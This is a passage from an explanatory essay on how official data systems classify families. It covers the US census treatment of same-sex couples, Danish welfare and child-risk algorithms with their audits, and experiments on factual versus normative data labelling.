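Fields and Clark had seen what the 2000 rule would do before it took effect. In April 1998 the Bureau held a rehearsal of the census, and they examined the unedited answers from Sacramento in California and from Columbia, South Carolina, with 11 surrounding counties:

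| Same-sex couples in the rehearsal | Sacramento | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Reported being spouses | 360 | 849 |
| Reported being unmarried partners | 819 | 326 |
| Spouses with children at home | 50–60% | 45–50% |
| Partners with children at home | 8–20% | 18–22% |

The reported spouses were also older than the unmarried partners. In Sacramento, fewer than half of householders with reported spouses identified only as white, compared with about 80 per cent of those with unmarried partners. *Unbinding the Ties* concludes that merging the two groups misrepresents both.

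The merged figures could also mislead anyone comparing the two places. At the midpoint of each range in the table, about 27 per cent of all same-sex couples in Sacramento had children at home, against 40 per cent in South Carolina. An analyst with only the edited data couldn't have discovered that nearly all of this gap comes from the different proportions of spouses and partners in the two places. With Sacramento's proportions, the South Carolina figure would have been about 28 per cent.

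Fields and Clark suggested that couples raising children might be more likely to think of themselves as married, but said they couldn't verify this. But married men and women are also older than unmarried partners and more likely to have children, so a group containing many households like Robert and Susan's would show the same pattern.

The paper's counts fit that explanation well. Same-sex couples made up 0.7 per cent of all reported spouses in Sacramento and 0.8 per cent in South Carolina. Among unmarried partners, their share was 11 per cent in Sacramento and 4 per cent in South Carolina. We would expect similar rates among spouses if most of the reported same-sex spouses were married different-sex couples who had ticked a wrong box. It is harder to see why real same-sex couples would make up almost the same share of spouses in two such different places. The merged category therefore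 probably hid many mistakes as well as a real difference in how couples saw themselves.

### A rare mistake in a large group

Suppose that 0.5 per cent of 50 million opposite-sex couples mark one partner's sex wrongly. The rate is only an illustration, but the result is large:

50,000,000 × 0.005 = 250,000 false same-sex couples

Mistakes in the other direction don't cancel these out. If there were 300,000 real same-sex couples and they made mistakes at the same rate, only 1,500 would disappear from the count. The census would show 548,500 same-sex couples, and 46 per cent of them would actually be opposite-sex couples, even though 99.5 per cent of all couples had answered correctly.

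Statisticians call this a base-rate problem because the outcome depends on how common each group is. Black and colleagues compare it to an HIV test that is wrong 1% of the time, used in a population where 1% of people are infected. Among 10,000 people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are infected and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 who are not, so half of the positive results are false.

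The same arithmetic undermines the Bureau's third reason. Answers to the sex question are very reliable across the whole population, but the editing rule applied only to forms that showed two spouses of the same sex, where mistakes are concentrated.

Black and colleagues looked for such mistakes by comparing the 2000 census with the Current Population Survey, in which a computer prompts interviewers to ask again when two people of the same sex say they are married. In that survey, 9 per cent of male couples and 19 per cent of female couples had children at home, compared with 23 and 35 per cent in the census. When the researchers left out the couples whose marital status the Bureau had replaced, the census figures fell to 8 and 20 per cent. They concluded that over 40 per cent of the couples recorded as same-sex in the 2000 census were probably different-sex couples. The survey contained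 only 208 same-sex couples, but the gap between its figures and the original census figures is wide.

O'Connell and Gooding objected that this reasoning treats every reassigned spouse as a mistake, and some evidence supported them. The American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the Bureau, collects some answers by telephone or in person, and its interviewers' screens also asked for confirmation of same-sex spouses. Between 2003 and 2007, these interviews still produced between 0.5 and 0.9 reported spouses for every unmarried partner. In Massachusetts, the share of same-sex couples who reported being spouses rose from 44 per cent in 2004 to 57 per cent in 2005, just after they gained the right to marry, and ticking errors wouldn't produce that rise.

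### Checking names and Social Security records

To estimate how many couples were like Robert and Susan, the Bureau used first names. For each state, it calculated how often people with a given name had ticked "male", and expressed this as an index from 0 to 1,000. A name with an index of 950 belonged to someone recorded as male 95 per cent of the time. In the 2010 census data, O'Connell and Feliz reclassified a couple as opposite-sex if someone recorded as a man had a name with an index of 50 or below, or someone recorded as a woman had one of 950 or above.

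Texas, for example, had 31,763 recorded male couples. The householder had a woman's name in 2,193 of them, and the partner did in 7,193. Since 35 couples were in both groups, 2,193 + 7,193 − 35 = 9,351 couples, or 29 per cent, included at least one woman's name. The larger number among partners is a sign of ticking errors. Most married couples name the husband as householder, so an error that records them as two men has to be in the answer for the wife, who is counted as the partner. In a 2004 test census in Queens, New York, O'Connell and Lofquist found far more doubtful names among householders than partners in recorded female couples who had reported being spouses.

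The correction removed more than a quarter of the national total:

| 2010 census | Original count | Corrected estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported spouses | 349,377 | 131,729 | 62% |
| Unmarried partners | 552,620 | 514,735 | 7% |
| All same-sex couples | 901,997 | 646,464 | 28% |

The count of same-sex spouses fell far more because 56.5 million opposite-sex married couples could have made the mistake, compared with only 6.8 million unmarried ones. The design of the form also mattered. O'Connell and Feliz estimate about three false same-sex couples for every 1,000 opposite-sex households that mailed back a form, and about ten per 1,000 where interviewers visited people who hadn't replied and filled in a paper form laid out as a grid.

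They also applied the 2010 error rates to the 2000 census, which cut its count of same-sex spouses from 253,377 to 44,338. This estimate is much rougher. In six states, it predicted more false same-sex spouses than the total number of same-sex spouses the census had recorded.

The name index can't help with names such as Kelly or Morgan, which both sexes use. O'Connell and Feliz used it only to remove couples from the same-sex count, not to find same-sex couples who had been counted as opposite-sex because of their own mistakes on the form. O'Connell and Gooding had earlier modelled a correction in both directions, which raised the total number of same-sex couples for 2000 from 0.6 million to between 1.1 and 1.6 million. That increase doesn't show a vast undercount, because if even 1 per cent of the 59 million opposite-sex couples included someone with an unusual name for their sex, the correction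 would add about 590,000 couples, most of them probably in error.

Kreider and Lofquist (2015), in *Matching survey data with administrative records to evaluate reports of same-sex married couples*, tested the index by linking about 57 million couples from the 2010 census to Social Security records, which include each person's sex. Of the 306,587 linked couples who reported being same-sex spouses, 73 per cent were a man and a woman in those records, compared with 7 per cent of same-sex unmarried partners. Where a name clearly indicated a sex, it matched the Social Security record about 97 to 99 per cent of the time for most groups. The name correction was therefore, if anything, too cautious.

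Social Security records aren't perfect either. Kreider and Lofquist had no Social Security numbers for the people in the census, so they matched on details such as name, address and age, and will have linked some people to the wrong record. Some people had changed their recorded sex, but this affected only about 1 per cent of couples, far too few to explain the result. The match also weakens the earlier evidence from interviews. In the 2010 American Community Survey, 46 per cent of the same-sex spouses recorded by interviewers were opposite-sex couples in the Social Security file, despite the on-screen prompt for interviewers to confirm the answers. The prompt didn't include an instruction to read the question aloud.

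The U.S. Census Bureau handled this correction more openly than it had the 2000 edit. In September 2011 it released the revised estimates alongside the original counts and the survey figures, so readers could see what the correction had changed.

### The new rule and the new question

In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the federal definition of marriage in the Defense of Marriage Act. *Counting Households Containing Same-Sex Couples* argues that the Act had also slowed work on better ways to identify households with same-sex couples. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Same-Sex Married Couples Edit Change in 2013 ACS PUMS Files* records that, starting with the 2013 American Community Survey, the Bureau's data editing kept same-sex married couples as married instead of recoding them as unmarried partners.

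Robert's mistake could still cause a couple to be recorded as two married women, so the Bureau also needed a better question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About Same-Sex Couple Households* (2013) reports that, in tests of possible wordings, same-sex couples who had legally married anywhere tended to choose "now married", even if their home state didn't recognise the marriage. From 2019 the survey split the old answers into "opposite-sex husband/wife/spouse", "opposite-sex unmarried partner" and the two same-sex equivalents. The 2020 census used the same four options.

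Robert now has to tick "opposite-sex" for Susan, which conflicts with the answer "female" for both of them. According to PRB, a population research organisation, the online survey prompts him to revise his answers. Walker, Kreider and Taylor (2022) describe a further change in processing for households where the conflict remains. Ann and Carol's answers are consistent, and the Bureau reports them as a married couple. It also redesigned its tables to show married and unmarried couples for each combination of sexes, which removed the old objection about layout.

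The 2020 census counted 668,497 same-sex spouses and 500,073 same-sex unmarried partners, according to Fortune (2023). The number of spouses was about five times the corrected figure for 2010. Part of that rise must reflect the spread of legal marriage, but the census question had also changed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

For some people the wording mattered as much as the count. A respondent in Rhode Island, where the Bureau tested the 2020 form, told LAist that with the new answers, everybody filling it in "sees that we exist". Correcting the totals could not have given her that recognition. The form still did not identify single gay people, because it asked about couples and not about sexual orientation.

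### What evidence settled, and what took a change of law

The names, the children and the Social Security records all show that many recorded same-sex spouses were a man and a woman. People who support same-sex marriage and people who oppose it can both accept that a couple like Robert and Susan doesn't belong in the count. The evidence also shows that some same-sex spouses were recorded correctly. Estimates of the share recorded in error still differ, but better data could narrow the range.

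Better data could not have settled how to record Ann and Carol. Suppose they had married in Boston in 2005 and an interviewer had confirmed every answer. The Bureau would still have changed "spouse" to "unmarried partner", because the couple didn't meet the federal definition. The edited record would have been correct under federal law and wrong under Massachusetts law. The Bureau began to keep such answers in 2013 because federal law had changed, not because it had learned anything new about these couples. The new question didn't make the data more reliable until six years later.

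The court's decision settled which definition the Bureau would use, but not the moral disagreement behind it. Someone who believes that marriage can only join a man and a woman will still regard "spouse" on Ann and Carol's form as an error. The decision also left open whether "spouse" should mean a legal status or a couple's own view of their relationship. The relationship question still doesn't ask for a marriage licence, so if Ann and Carol had never legally married, they could tick "same-sex husband/wife/spouse" today and the Bureau would count them as married.

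## Family circumstances as risk indicators in Danish welfare systems

In the American census, people disagreed about what a couple's record should say. Danish officials and researchers have built models that use family records, largely as they stand, to pick out people who may need a closer look. One model searches for people who claim single people's benefits while living with a partner. Two other projects tried to predict which children would come to harm. People usually defend including family circumstances in such models by saying that they help predict these outcomes.

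### How "Really Single" finds unusual households

Denmark pays extra child allowance to single parents and a supplement to single pensioners. Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays these benefits, checks the claims with a model called "Really Single". The fullest public account is Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), which draws on interviews with officials and on redacted documents that the agency released. The model scores people who already receive the benefits, and staff get a list of cases to investigate. The agency stresses that a caseworker reviews each case before taking any action.

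The known inputs include income, marital status, whether the claimant has lived with a partner, and how long they have lived in the area and the country. Another is how long ago the father of a new child was single. A "housing score" uses the floor area and number of rooms, and another score rates how atypical the residents are. The agency redacted how it calculates these two scores, but they appear to strongly affect the result.

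Really Single uses a form of anomaly detection, which means finding the cases least like the rest. Its method is called an isolation forest, and it works by repeatedly splitting the data:

1. The program takes a sample of claimants and picks one input at random, such as the number of people registered at the address.
2. It picks a random cut-off between the lowest and highest values, and splits the sample into those below and those above.
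3. It splits each part again, with a new input and a new cut-off, until every claimant is alone.
4. It repeats this on many samples and averages the number of splits that it took to isolate each person. The fewer the splits, the more unusual the person.

Suppose the number of residents is the only input, and five claimants live in homes with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12 residents. The first cut-off falls somewhere between 1 and 12. In 8 cases out of 11 it falls between 4 and 12, which isolates the largest household at once. To isolate the household of three, the program has to make a cut on each side of it. On average, it takes about 1.3 splits to isolate the household of 12 and about 3.4 to isolate the household of three.

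None of these steps uses information about fraud. Amnesty International's report lists Really Single as unsupervised in its table of models, meaning that it learned without examples of false claims. Elsewhere the report calls it supervised, so it may have learned partly from labelled cases.

### From rarity to suspicion

To treat an unusual household as suspicious, the agency must also assume that people who wrongly claim as single live in ways that honest claimants don't. This is sometimes plausible. An official gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat, some of whom may well live elsewhere. Someone registered alone in a large home may have a partner registered at another address.

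But a household can look ordinary or unusual whether or not it is honest. A woman who lives with an unregistered partner in a two-room flat may resemble thousands of women who live alone. A husband whose wife has moved into a nursing home is still registered as married but lives alone, perhaps in a home with room for two. Amnesty International interviewed a man in this position who had been married for 46 years. His municipality had written to ask whether he should now count as separated, and he had to sign a letter saying that he and his wife were still married. There is no evidence that the model prompted the municipality's letter, but the case shows how easily officials can misread such a household.

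Homes with several generations are also likely to stand out. A 2022 Danish study cited by Amnesty International found that 3 per cent of older people from the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 14 per cent of older Arabs, 22 per cent of older people from Turkey and 41 per cent of those from Pakistan. People on low incomes may also share crowded homes because they can't afford their own. In a population where most people live in small households, a method that flags unusual households will tend to pick out these groups, even if they make no more false claims than anyone else.

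Some households may look unusual because their records are wrong. An official told Amnesty International that the housing register contains many mistakes, since some entries date from when the house was built. If a family has added two bedrooms without reporting them, their home will look more crowded than it is.

The rule investigators apply is itself open to dispute. Under the agency's guidelines, people cohabit if they share a household with someone they could marry and have the financial and practical advantages of a couple. They needn't be in a relationship, and according to the guidelines there are "no fixed boundaries" between single and cohabiting. Mara, from the invented fostering agency, would probably count as cohabiting with Jon. A widow living with her adult son presumably would not, because she couldn't marry him, but the model might still classify their household as atypical.

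A former head of a citizens' service described a harder case from before the agency existed. A divorced couple lived on different floors of the same building, ate together twice a week, and shared an old car for driving their three children around. His staff suspected a common household. He knew the same facts but thought the parents led separate lives and had made a very good arrangement, and he warned his staff against imposing their own idea of a family.

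### What the 54 per cent figure shows

The agency told Amnesty International that in 2023, 54 per cent of the cases its control unit opened through Really Single were legitimate, meaning that the people investigated were entitled to their money. An investigation can be distressing even when it clears the person. A charity for older people described pensioners who had to explain how often they ate with a friend and whether they did household tasks for each other.

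The figure does not show that the model performs badly, because that depends on what the agency would find by other means, and there is no published comparison rate. If 5 per cent of all single claimants received money wrongly, opening cases at random would find 5 in every 100, so 46 would be a large improvement. If investigating neighbours' tip-offs also found 46 in 100, the model would be no more precise than the tip-offs. The figure also leaves out the false claims that the model missed and doesn't separate fraud from honest mistakes.

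A single average also cannot show which families are most often investigated over legitimate claims. Suppose the unit opened 100 cases, half of them involving multi-generational homes. If 40 of those 50 claims were legitimate, and only 14 of the other 50, the overall figure would be 54 per cent. It would be the same if each group had 27 legitimate claims. And since the investigators decide which claims are legitimate, the figure measures how well the model matches the agency's own flexible definition of cohabitation.

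### Amnesty International's case and the agency's reply

Amnesty International argues that Really Single encodes the dominant groups' idea of a normal household. Inputs that look neutral, such as the size of a home, can disadvantage migrants, disabled people, older people and the poor. Amnesty calls this indirect discrimination and wants the agency to reconsider its use of unusual living arrangements as a sign of fraud.

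The agency rejected the finding that its models have discriminatory structures built into them, but didn't explain why. It also said that its checks have a clear purpose, are proportionate and comply with the law. The agency has a legitimate interest in these checks, because money paid to people who aren't entitled to it is not available for those who are.

Amnesty International makes a good case that the model could single out certain families, but it has not measured whether it does. Amnesty's researchers explain in *How We Did It*, an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), that the agency refused to give them the code and the data. The agency said that disclosure would help fraudsters, that it held no demographic data on the people its models scored, and that it overwrote old lists of high-risk cases. If the agency has neither the demographic data nor the old lists,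 it also lacks the evidence to show that its model treats different groups equally.

Amnesty International also says that the agency "must ensure false positives do not occur". No method of choosing cases could meet that demand, because the agency investigates to find out something it doesn't yet know. It would be more workable to ask the agency to publish how often it investigates different kinds of household and how often the investigated claims prove legitimate.

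### Gladsaxe's search for children at risk

In 2016, staff in Gladsaxe, a municipality of about 70,000 people near Copenhagen, realised that they often did not identify children in distress until they were between 8 and 12 years old. Old files showed that different departments had each noticed signs of trouble earlier, but nobody had combined these observations. Kristensen (2022), in *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* ("Why the Gladsaxe model failed"), describes the case using documents and interviews with 13 politicians, managers and specialists in the municipality.

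Staff drew up a list of 44 possible risk indicators for children aged up to six. A program would then compare vulnerable children with the others and build a decision tree, a branching series of questions that sorts cases into groups, each with a percentage risk. If the model flagged a family, a specialist would look at the data and either delete the case or ask the family for consent to take it further. If the parents refused, the municipality would delete the case.

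Most people heard of the project as a points system. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, citing a 2018 newspaper article, lists 3,000 points for parents' mental health, 1,000 for a missed medical appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dental appointment. It also lists divorce, but without a figure. Kristensen says the media were wrong about the points and that the program was meant to determine from the data which combinations of indicators mattered. The interviews were all with insiders, who had reason to play down the press reports, but Kristensen also had access to the project's internal papers.

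Gladsaxe municipality clearly considered using divorce as a risk indicator. In *Algorithmic constructions of risk*, Ratner and Elmholdt (2023) quote the project manager, who named divorce as one of the early signs the municipality had failed to act on. They also found "parent status" among the possible indicators. But Gladsaxe never finished the model, so divorce never received a final weight and might have dropped out during training.

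The project needed an exemption from data protection law because it would combine records from several departments. The council voted 24 to 1 to apply for one. The ministry refused in December 2017, but suggested that a forthcoming law might allow the project. In March 2018 the Danish government included the early detection of vulnerable children in *Ét Danmark uden parallelsamfund* ("A Denmark without parallel societies"), its plan to abolish what it called ghettos. The government cited Gladsaxe as an inspiration. Critics compared the project to Orwell's *1984* and to surveillance in China.

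The new law that Parliament passed in May 2018 did not include the permission Gladsaxe needed. That December, thieves stole four computers from the town hall, including one that held about 20,000 personal identity numbers. The theft had no direct connection to the project, but a governing party withdrew its support, and the steering group shelved the project in January 2019. Kristensen concludes that Gladsaxe gave up the project to preserve residents' trust. Nobody had tested whether the model worked or settled whether it should count divorce as a risk indicator.

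### Decision Support and its audit

Decision Support was meant for a later stage, after someone had reported a concern about a child. In 2019 Danish municipalities received 138,088 such notifications concerning 79,024 children, and social workers had to make an initial assessment of each notification within 24 hours. A research team built the Decision Support model, which gave each child a risk score from 1 to 10, and tried it on 208 cases in two municipalities between November 2018 and February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) obtained the formula through a freedom of information request and audited it in *Failing Our Youngest*.

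The developers had no direct record of maltreatment, so they used three proxies. They labelled a child as maltreated if, within 180 days of a notification, one of these things happened:

- The authorities placed the child outside the home, for example in foster care.
- They received a severe notification, meaning that someone had abused the child, the child had committed a crime, or a parent had a substance abuse problem.
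- They started a preventive measure, a category that ranges from practical help for the family to foster care.

Hansen and colleagues couldn't establish which preventive measures the developers counted as signs of maltreatment. If they counted them all, a child could have been labelled as maltreated for being offered a place in a youth club. The proxies also overlapped with the inputs, because the developers used the three kinds of severe notification both as features and to define maltreatment.

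The developers started with about 300 features, including the parents' marital status. They then used Lasso, a method that shrinks the weights of features that add little to a prediction and drops many of them. The nine that remained were the child's age, two counts of recent notifications, three types of notification, and three records of earlier interventions and placements. Marital status was not among them, but it may still be related to the outcome, since Lasso can drop a feature when others already contain the same information.

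For a child with no earlier interventions or placements, the published formula comes to roughly:

score = −0.035 + 0.0112 × age + 0.044 for one recent notification + 0.102 if that notification concerns a parent's substance abuse

The developers then converted this number to the scale from 1 to 10. Hansen and colleagues tested it on three invented children:

| Child | Result of the formula | Score shown |
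|---|---|---|
| Aged 17, no notifications | 0.155 | 8 |
| Aged 12, one notification, for example for missing school | 0.143 | 7 |
| Newborn, one notification about the parents' substance abuse | 0.111 | 6 |

Being 17 rather than newborn adds about 0.19 to the score. A notification about a parent's substance abuse adds only about 0.15, so a teenager nobody has ever raised a concern about ranks above a baby in obvious danger. Social workers would use the tool only after a notification, so the 17-year-old is a test of the formula and unlikely to come up in practice. The other two children are the kind the tool was built for, and their scores are just as hard to defend.

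The training data help to explain this. They covered only children about whom someone had already notified the authorities, which left out the many teenagers who had caused no concern. Older children also attract more notifications and placements, perhaps partly because babies can't tell anyone what is happening to them. In the trial, the program gave a two-year-old with suspected neglect a risk score of 1. The social worker had scored the risk at 9 and kept that score.

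Social workers revised their assessments in 21 per cent of cases. One raised a 16-year-old's risk from 4 to 8 after seeing the model's score of 10. Such revisions could make the model seem more accurate than it is. If a high score persuades a social worker to place a child in care, the placement will later count as evidence that the score was right.

The researchers then developed a new version that used placement outside the home as its only measure of maltreatment. Ratner and Elmholdt report that after a public dispute about its legality, the team decided in June 2022 to test it only on artificial cases.

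### Does family form predict harm?

A developer can defend using divorce or household size as a risk indicator without disapproving of either. The purpose is to find false claims or children in danger, and if family circumstances help with that, leaving them out means missing some cases. The developer also does not have to rely on prejudice, because training tends to give little weight to features that do not improve predictions. This defence is strong if family form predicts harm, if the outcome in the records is actual harm, and if it is acceptable for officials to treat families differently because of the connection. Evidence can settle only the first two conditions.

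Research cited by Solaz and colleagues found some connection between family form and how children fare. But divorce is useful in a model only if it adds predictive information to the rest of the file. If children of divorced parents do worse mainly because their household has less money, adding divorce to a model that already includes income may improve its predictions only slightly.

Rosholm, of a Danish centre for child research, calculated the best weights for risk factors in early childhood support programmes and found that they varied with the outcome being predicted. The same factor could also need a different weight for the mother than for the father. A fixed number of points for divorce, like the one newspapers attributed to Gladsaxe, would therefore be hard to justify even to someone who cared only about prediction.

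Even a strong connection between a family circumstance and harm is a poor basis for predicting what will happen in a particular family. Suppose 1 per cent of children who live with two parents suffer serious harm, compared with 2 per cent of those who live with one. The risk is twice as high for children who live with one parent, but 98 out of 100 of them do not suffer serious harm.

### Harm or official attention

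Gladsaxe and the later version of Decision Support both used placement outside the home as their measure of harm. Officials decide on placements, and they can only place children they notice. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 children suffer serious harm, whether they live with one parent or two. If officials notice and place one in five of the harmed children living with two parents, but two in five of those living with one, the records will contain 10 placements per 1,000 children in the first group and 20 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate children living with one parent as twice as likely to be harmed, although the risk is the same.

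Testing the model on held-back cases wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same officials labelled those cases. The feature would predict what officials recorded, but not which children are at risk.

Danish officials may watch some kinds of family more closely than others. Nørup's *Construction of vulnerability among frontline workers* examines how frontline workers' categories and moral judgements, including their idea of "the usual suspects", affect early detection. Hansen and colleagues point out that wealthier parents can buy practical help privately, which keeps them out of the data. They also found that poorer municipalities tended to use more preventive measures, with a correlation of 0.48. That could reflect greater need as well as closer attention.

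Hansen and colleagues cite a Danish survey of adults born in 1984, in which 5.4 per cent reported physical abuse in childhood and 3 per cent physical neglect. Researchers could compare answers like these across family types to test whether the differences in placements reflect differences in harm. Memories are imperfect, but their errors don't come from the caseworkers' decisions that led to the placements.

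### Treating families differently

Even if divorce predicted real harm after a model accounted for everything else in the file, people could still disagree about whether officials should be allowed to act on it.

The case for using family circumstances as risk indicators starts with the child, who didn't choose them and can't ask for help. Officials in Gladsaxe said they felt obliged to use what the municipality already knew. Its former chief executive called this "the double ethics", because failing to use the data also raises an ethical question. A child nobody notices until age ten has lost years of possible support. Gladsaxe intended to offer help with the parents' consent, so for many families a mistaken flag might have led only to one unnecessary conversation.

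Social workers already take family circumstances into account, often in a hurry and with little information, so rejecting a model would not remove those circumstances from the decision. A researcher on the Decision Support project told Ratner and Elmholdt that social workers' assessments were in reality "guesswork". It is also much harder to find out how much weight a social worker gives to a divorce than how much weight a formula gives to a child's age, which anyone with the formula can work out, as Hansen and colleagues did.

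Opponents can reply that divorce is lawful, common and sometimes good for a child. A mother who leaves a violent partner may have made her daughter safer, but her divorce would still count as a risk indicator. An offer of help from child protection staff also differs from other offers because the same authority can take a child away. One Gladsaxe councillor worried that parents would refuse visits from the health visitor if they thought she was collecting data on them. If enough parents did so, the system would find fewer at-risk children early.

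What officials do with a prediction also matters. In Ljubljana, an "incomplete" family moved up the queue for a nursery place. Someone could accept that but object when a divorce prompts a call from child protection staff, or when an unusual household prompts a fraud investigation. The feature might predict equally well in all three cases, but an investigated household faces questions about its private life and may lose money, whereas moving up a nursery queue can only help a family.

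Gladsaxe also had an option besides using the model or waiting until children were ten. Its support team approached families without an algorithm, and the municipality's director for children said that none of the several hundred families involved had turned the help down. *Helhedsindsats for udsatte familier* ("Coordinated support for vulnerable families"; Hjelmar, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the municipality's work with such families from 2016 to 2019, and Kristensen describes the results as very good. So a municipality can offer effective help without scoring every family. But we can't tell from these results how many children the staff still overlooked, and the model was meant to find those children.

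## Asking people for facts or for judgements: a labelling experiment

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, an experiment with 3,373 people, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that annotators give different labels when asked for facts than when asked whether something breaks a rule. If a block of flats bans large dogs, for example, "Is this dog large?" and "Does this dog break the rule?" give different labels, even though the two questions seem equivalent. A developer who worries about prejudice in labels might ask annotators only for facts and let a program apply the rule, but the results may differ from the labels annotators would give if asked to judge.

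### Four rules and two sets of questions

The researchers wrote four fictional rules based on real ones: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for a block of flats, and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule listed three features, and anything with at least one of them broke the rule. The researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or short comments for each rule and had people label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

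Some participants did a factual task without knowing about the pet code. For each photograph, they said whether the dog was large, whether it was poorly groomed and whether it looked aggressive. If a participant said yes to any of these questions, a program recorded a violation. Others did a normative task, in which they read the code, said whether the dog broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each task, which gave 40,000 verdicts per task for each rule.

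| Rule | Features that break it | People (factual / normative) | Extra violations from the factual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | 439 / 601 | Under 8 points |
| Meal | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 241 / 262 | 15–20 points |
| Pet | Large; poorly groomed; aggressive-looking | 402 / 573 | 15–20 points |
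| Comment | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender and the like; threats; obscenity | 268 / 258 | Under 8 points |

The last column shows the average difference across all items, in percentage points. If 12 out of 20 people give factual answers that imply a dog violates the code, but only 8 out of 20 say that it does, the difference for that dog is 20 points.

Most of the difference between the two tasks comes from doubtful cases. Hardly anyone thinks a buttoned-up shirt and a suit jacket break a dress code, but people disagree about what counts as a short skirt. Verdicts differed significantly between the tasks for 3.5 per cent of comments and 37.8 per cent of meals. Among meals that people doing the factual task disagreed about, verdicts differed for 63 per cent.

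### Why the answers differ

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether people who read the rule answered differently simply because they knew more about the context. An outfit may show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party, so a third group got the factual questions along with some context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed significantly from the normative ones, and for meals and pets the context made no significant difference. It also made no significant difference whether people judged the rule before or after the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

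The researchers' own explanation is that people who know a rule is at stake give the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly calling a dog large is only a bad description, but wrongly finding a violation might harm its owner. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability *p* that a dog counts as large. If a false accusation costs *F* and a missed violation costs *M*, she should report a violation only when

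p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50 per cent if a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, and 67 per cent if a false accusation is twice as bad. At the higher threshold, an annotator who is 60 per cent sure that the dog is large would say that it is large but not that it breaks the rule. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't vary the consequences of a violation.

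People also make exceptions when a case falls under a rule's wording but not its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people about rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, introduced to stop unruly pets disturbing customers. A blind customer with a well-trained guide dog breaks the rule as written without causing that problem. Both the wording and the purpose affected whether people said someone had broken a rule.

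Someone who wants to make an exception may also redescribe the case. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* discusses "excuse validation", in which people who see that somebody broke a rule blamelessly claim that nobody broke it. Something similar might have happened in the 2023 experiment, since people doing the normative task reported 11 of the 12 features less often. But there is little to excuse in a photograph of a dog, so I suspect caution in close cases explains more of the gap than exceptions like those for guide dogs.

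Some of the gap may be arithmetic. Suppose a dog has none of the three features, and people wrongly say yes to each question 10 per cent of the time, independently. The program then records a violation for 1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent of people, because one mistaken yes is enough. Someone who answers a single question about the rule has only one chance to make that mistake. This can't account for the whole gap, because the individual features differed too.

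### What happened to the models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against normative labels for held-out items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate, and more often predicted violations where people had found none. On average, using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40 per cent noise to the labels, or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the training data. For comments, where results varied a lot between models, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for switching to a larger model.

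This test treats the normative labels as ground truth. A school that wanted its sugar limit enforced to the letter might prefer the factual labels, and models trained on those labels could well perform better by that standard. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that such systems are meant to reproduce the judgements people reach, and that people who decide leniently aren't obviously making a mistake. They point out that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. This is a good argument for automating a practice that people already accept, but a weaker one if the rule was written to curb lenient decisions.

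The gap may be a different size in other settings. All the participants lived in the United States or Canada, and their answers had no real consequences. The researchers selected items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so a more ordinary collection might show a smaller gap. They also recruited the groups in successive batches, so the groups may have differed. Demographic differences didn't explain the result, but only some participants had supplied those details. The researchers also didn't tell participants how big a dog had to be to count as large, and a more precise rule might have narrowed the gap.

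### Annotators' own views or one standard

Precise instructions are central to Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They distinguish "descriptive" instructions, which invite annotators to give their own views, from "prescriptive" ones, which tell annotators to apply a single written standard. (Confusingly, the 2023 experiment uses "descriptive" for its factual task.) They gave 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not:

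| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions, so telling people to apply a standard has little effect unless the standard is spelled out. The high agreement in the second group shows that people can apply detailed guidelines consistently, but it doesn't show whether the guidelines are good.

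Suppose 12 out of 20 annotators call the comment "Single parents should go to the back of the housing queue" hateful and eight don't. If the developer asked annotators for their own views, the split shows how people see such remarks, and keeping only the majority answer would lose that information. If the developer instead gave them guidelines that count hostility as hate speech only when it targets race, religion or sex, the 12 "hateful" labels are errors, and a majority vote would put the wrong answer in the dataset. If the guidelines didn't make clear whether family status counts, the split would be a reason to rewrite them.

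Röttger and colleagues don't think either kind of instruction is better in general. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs to ask annotators for their own views, while a platform training a model to enforce its policy needs them to apply that policy. They object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because those datasets neither survey opinion properly nor apply one standard consistently. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds that annotators working from written standards usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes storing it beside the label. Someone who rejected one guideline could then find the labels that depend on it.

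According to Balagopalan and colleagues, labellers given either kind of instruction still report facts, though subjective ones, because they are not asked directly whether a post violates a policy. The distinction seems slight, since deciding whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is already close to deciding whether it violates a policy.

### The two distinctions applied to a family record

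The family in this illustration is invented, and so are the numbers. Leo is seven and lives with his father. His aunt sleeps at the flat four nights a week. An agency could ask annotators about him in four ways:

| | Fact | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Own view** | Would you say there is one adult in the household? | Do you think this child lacks adequate care? |
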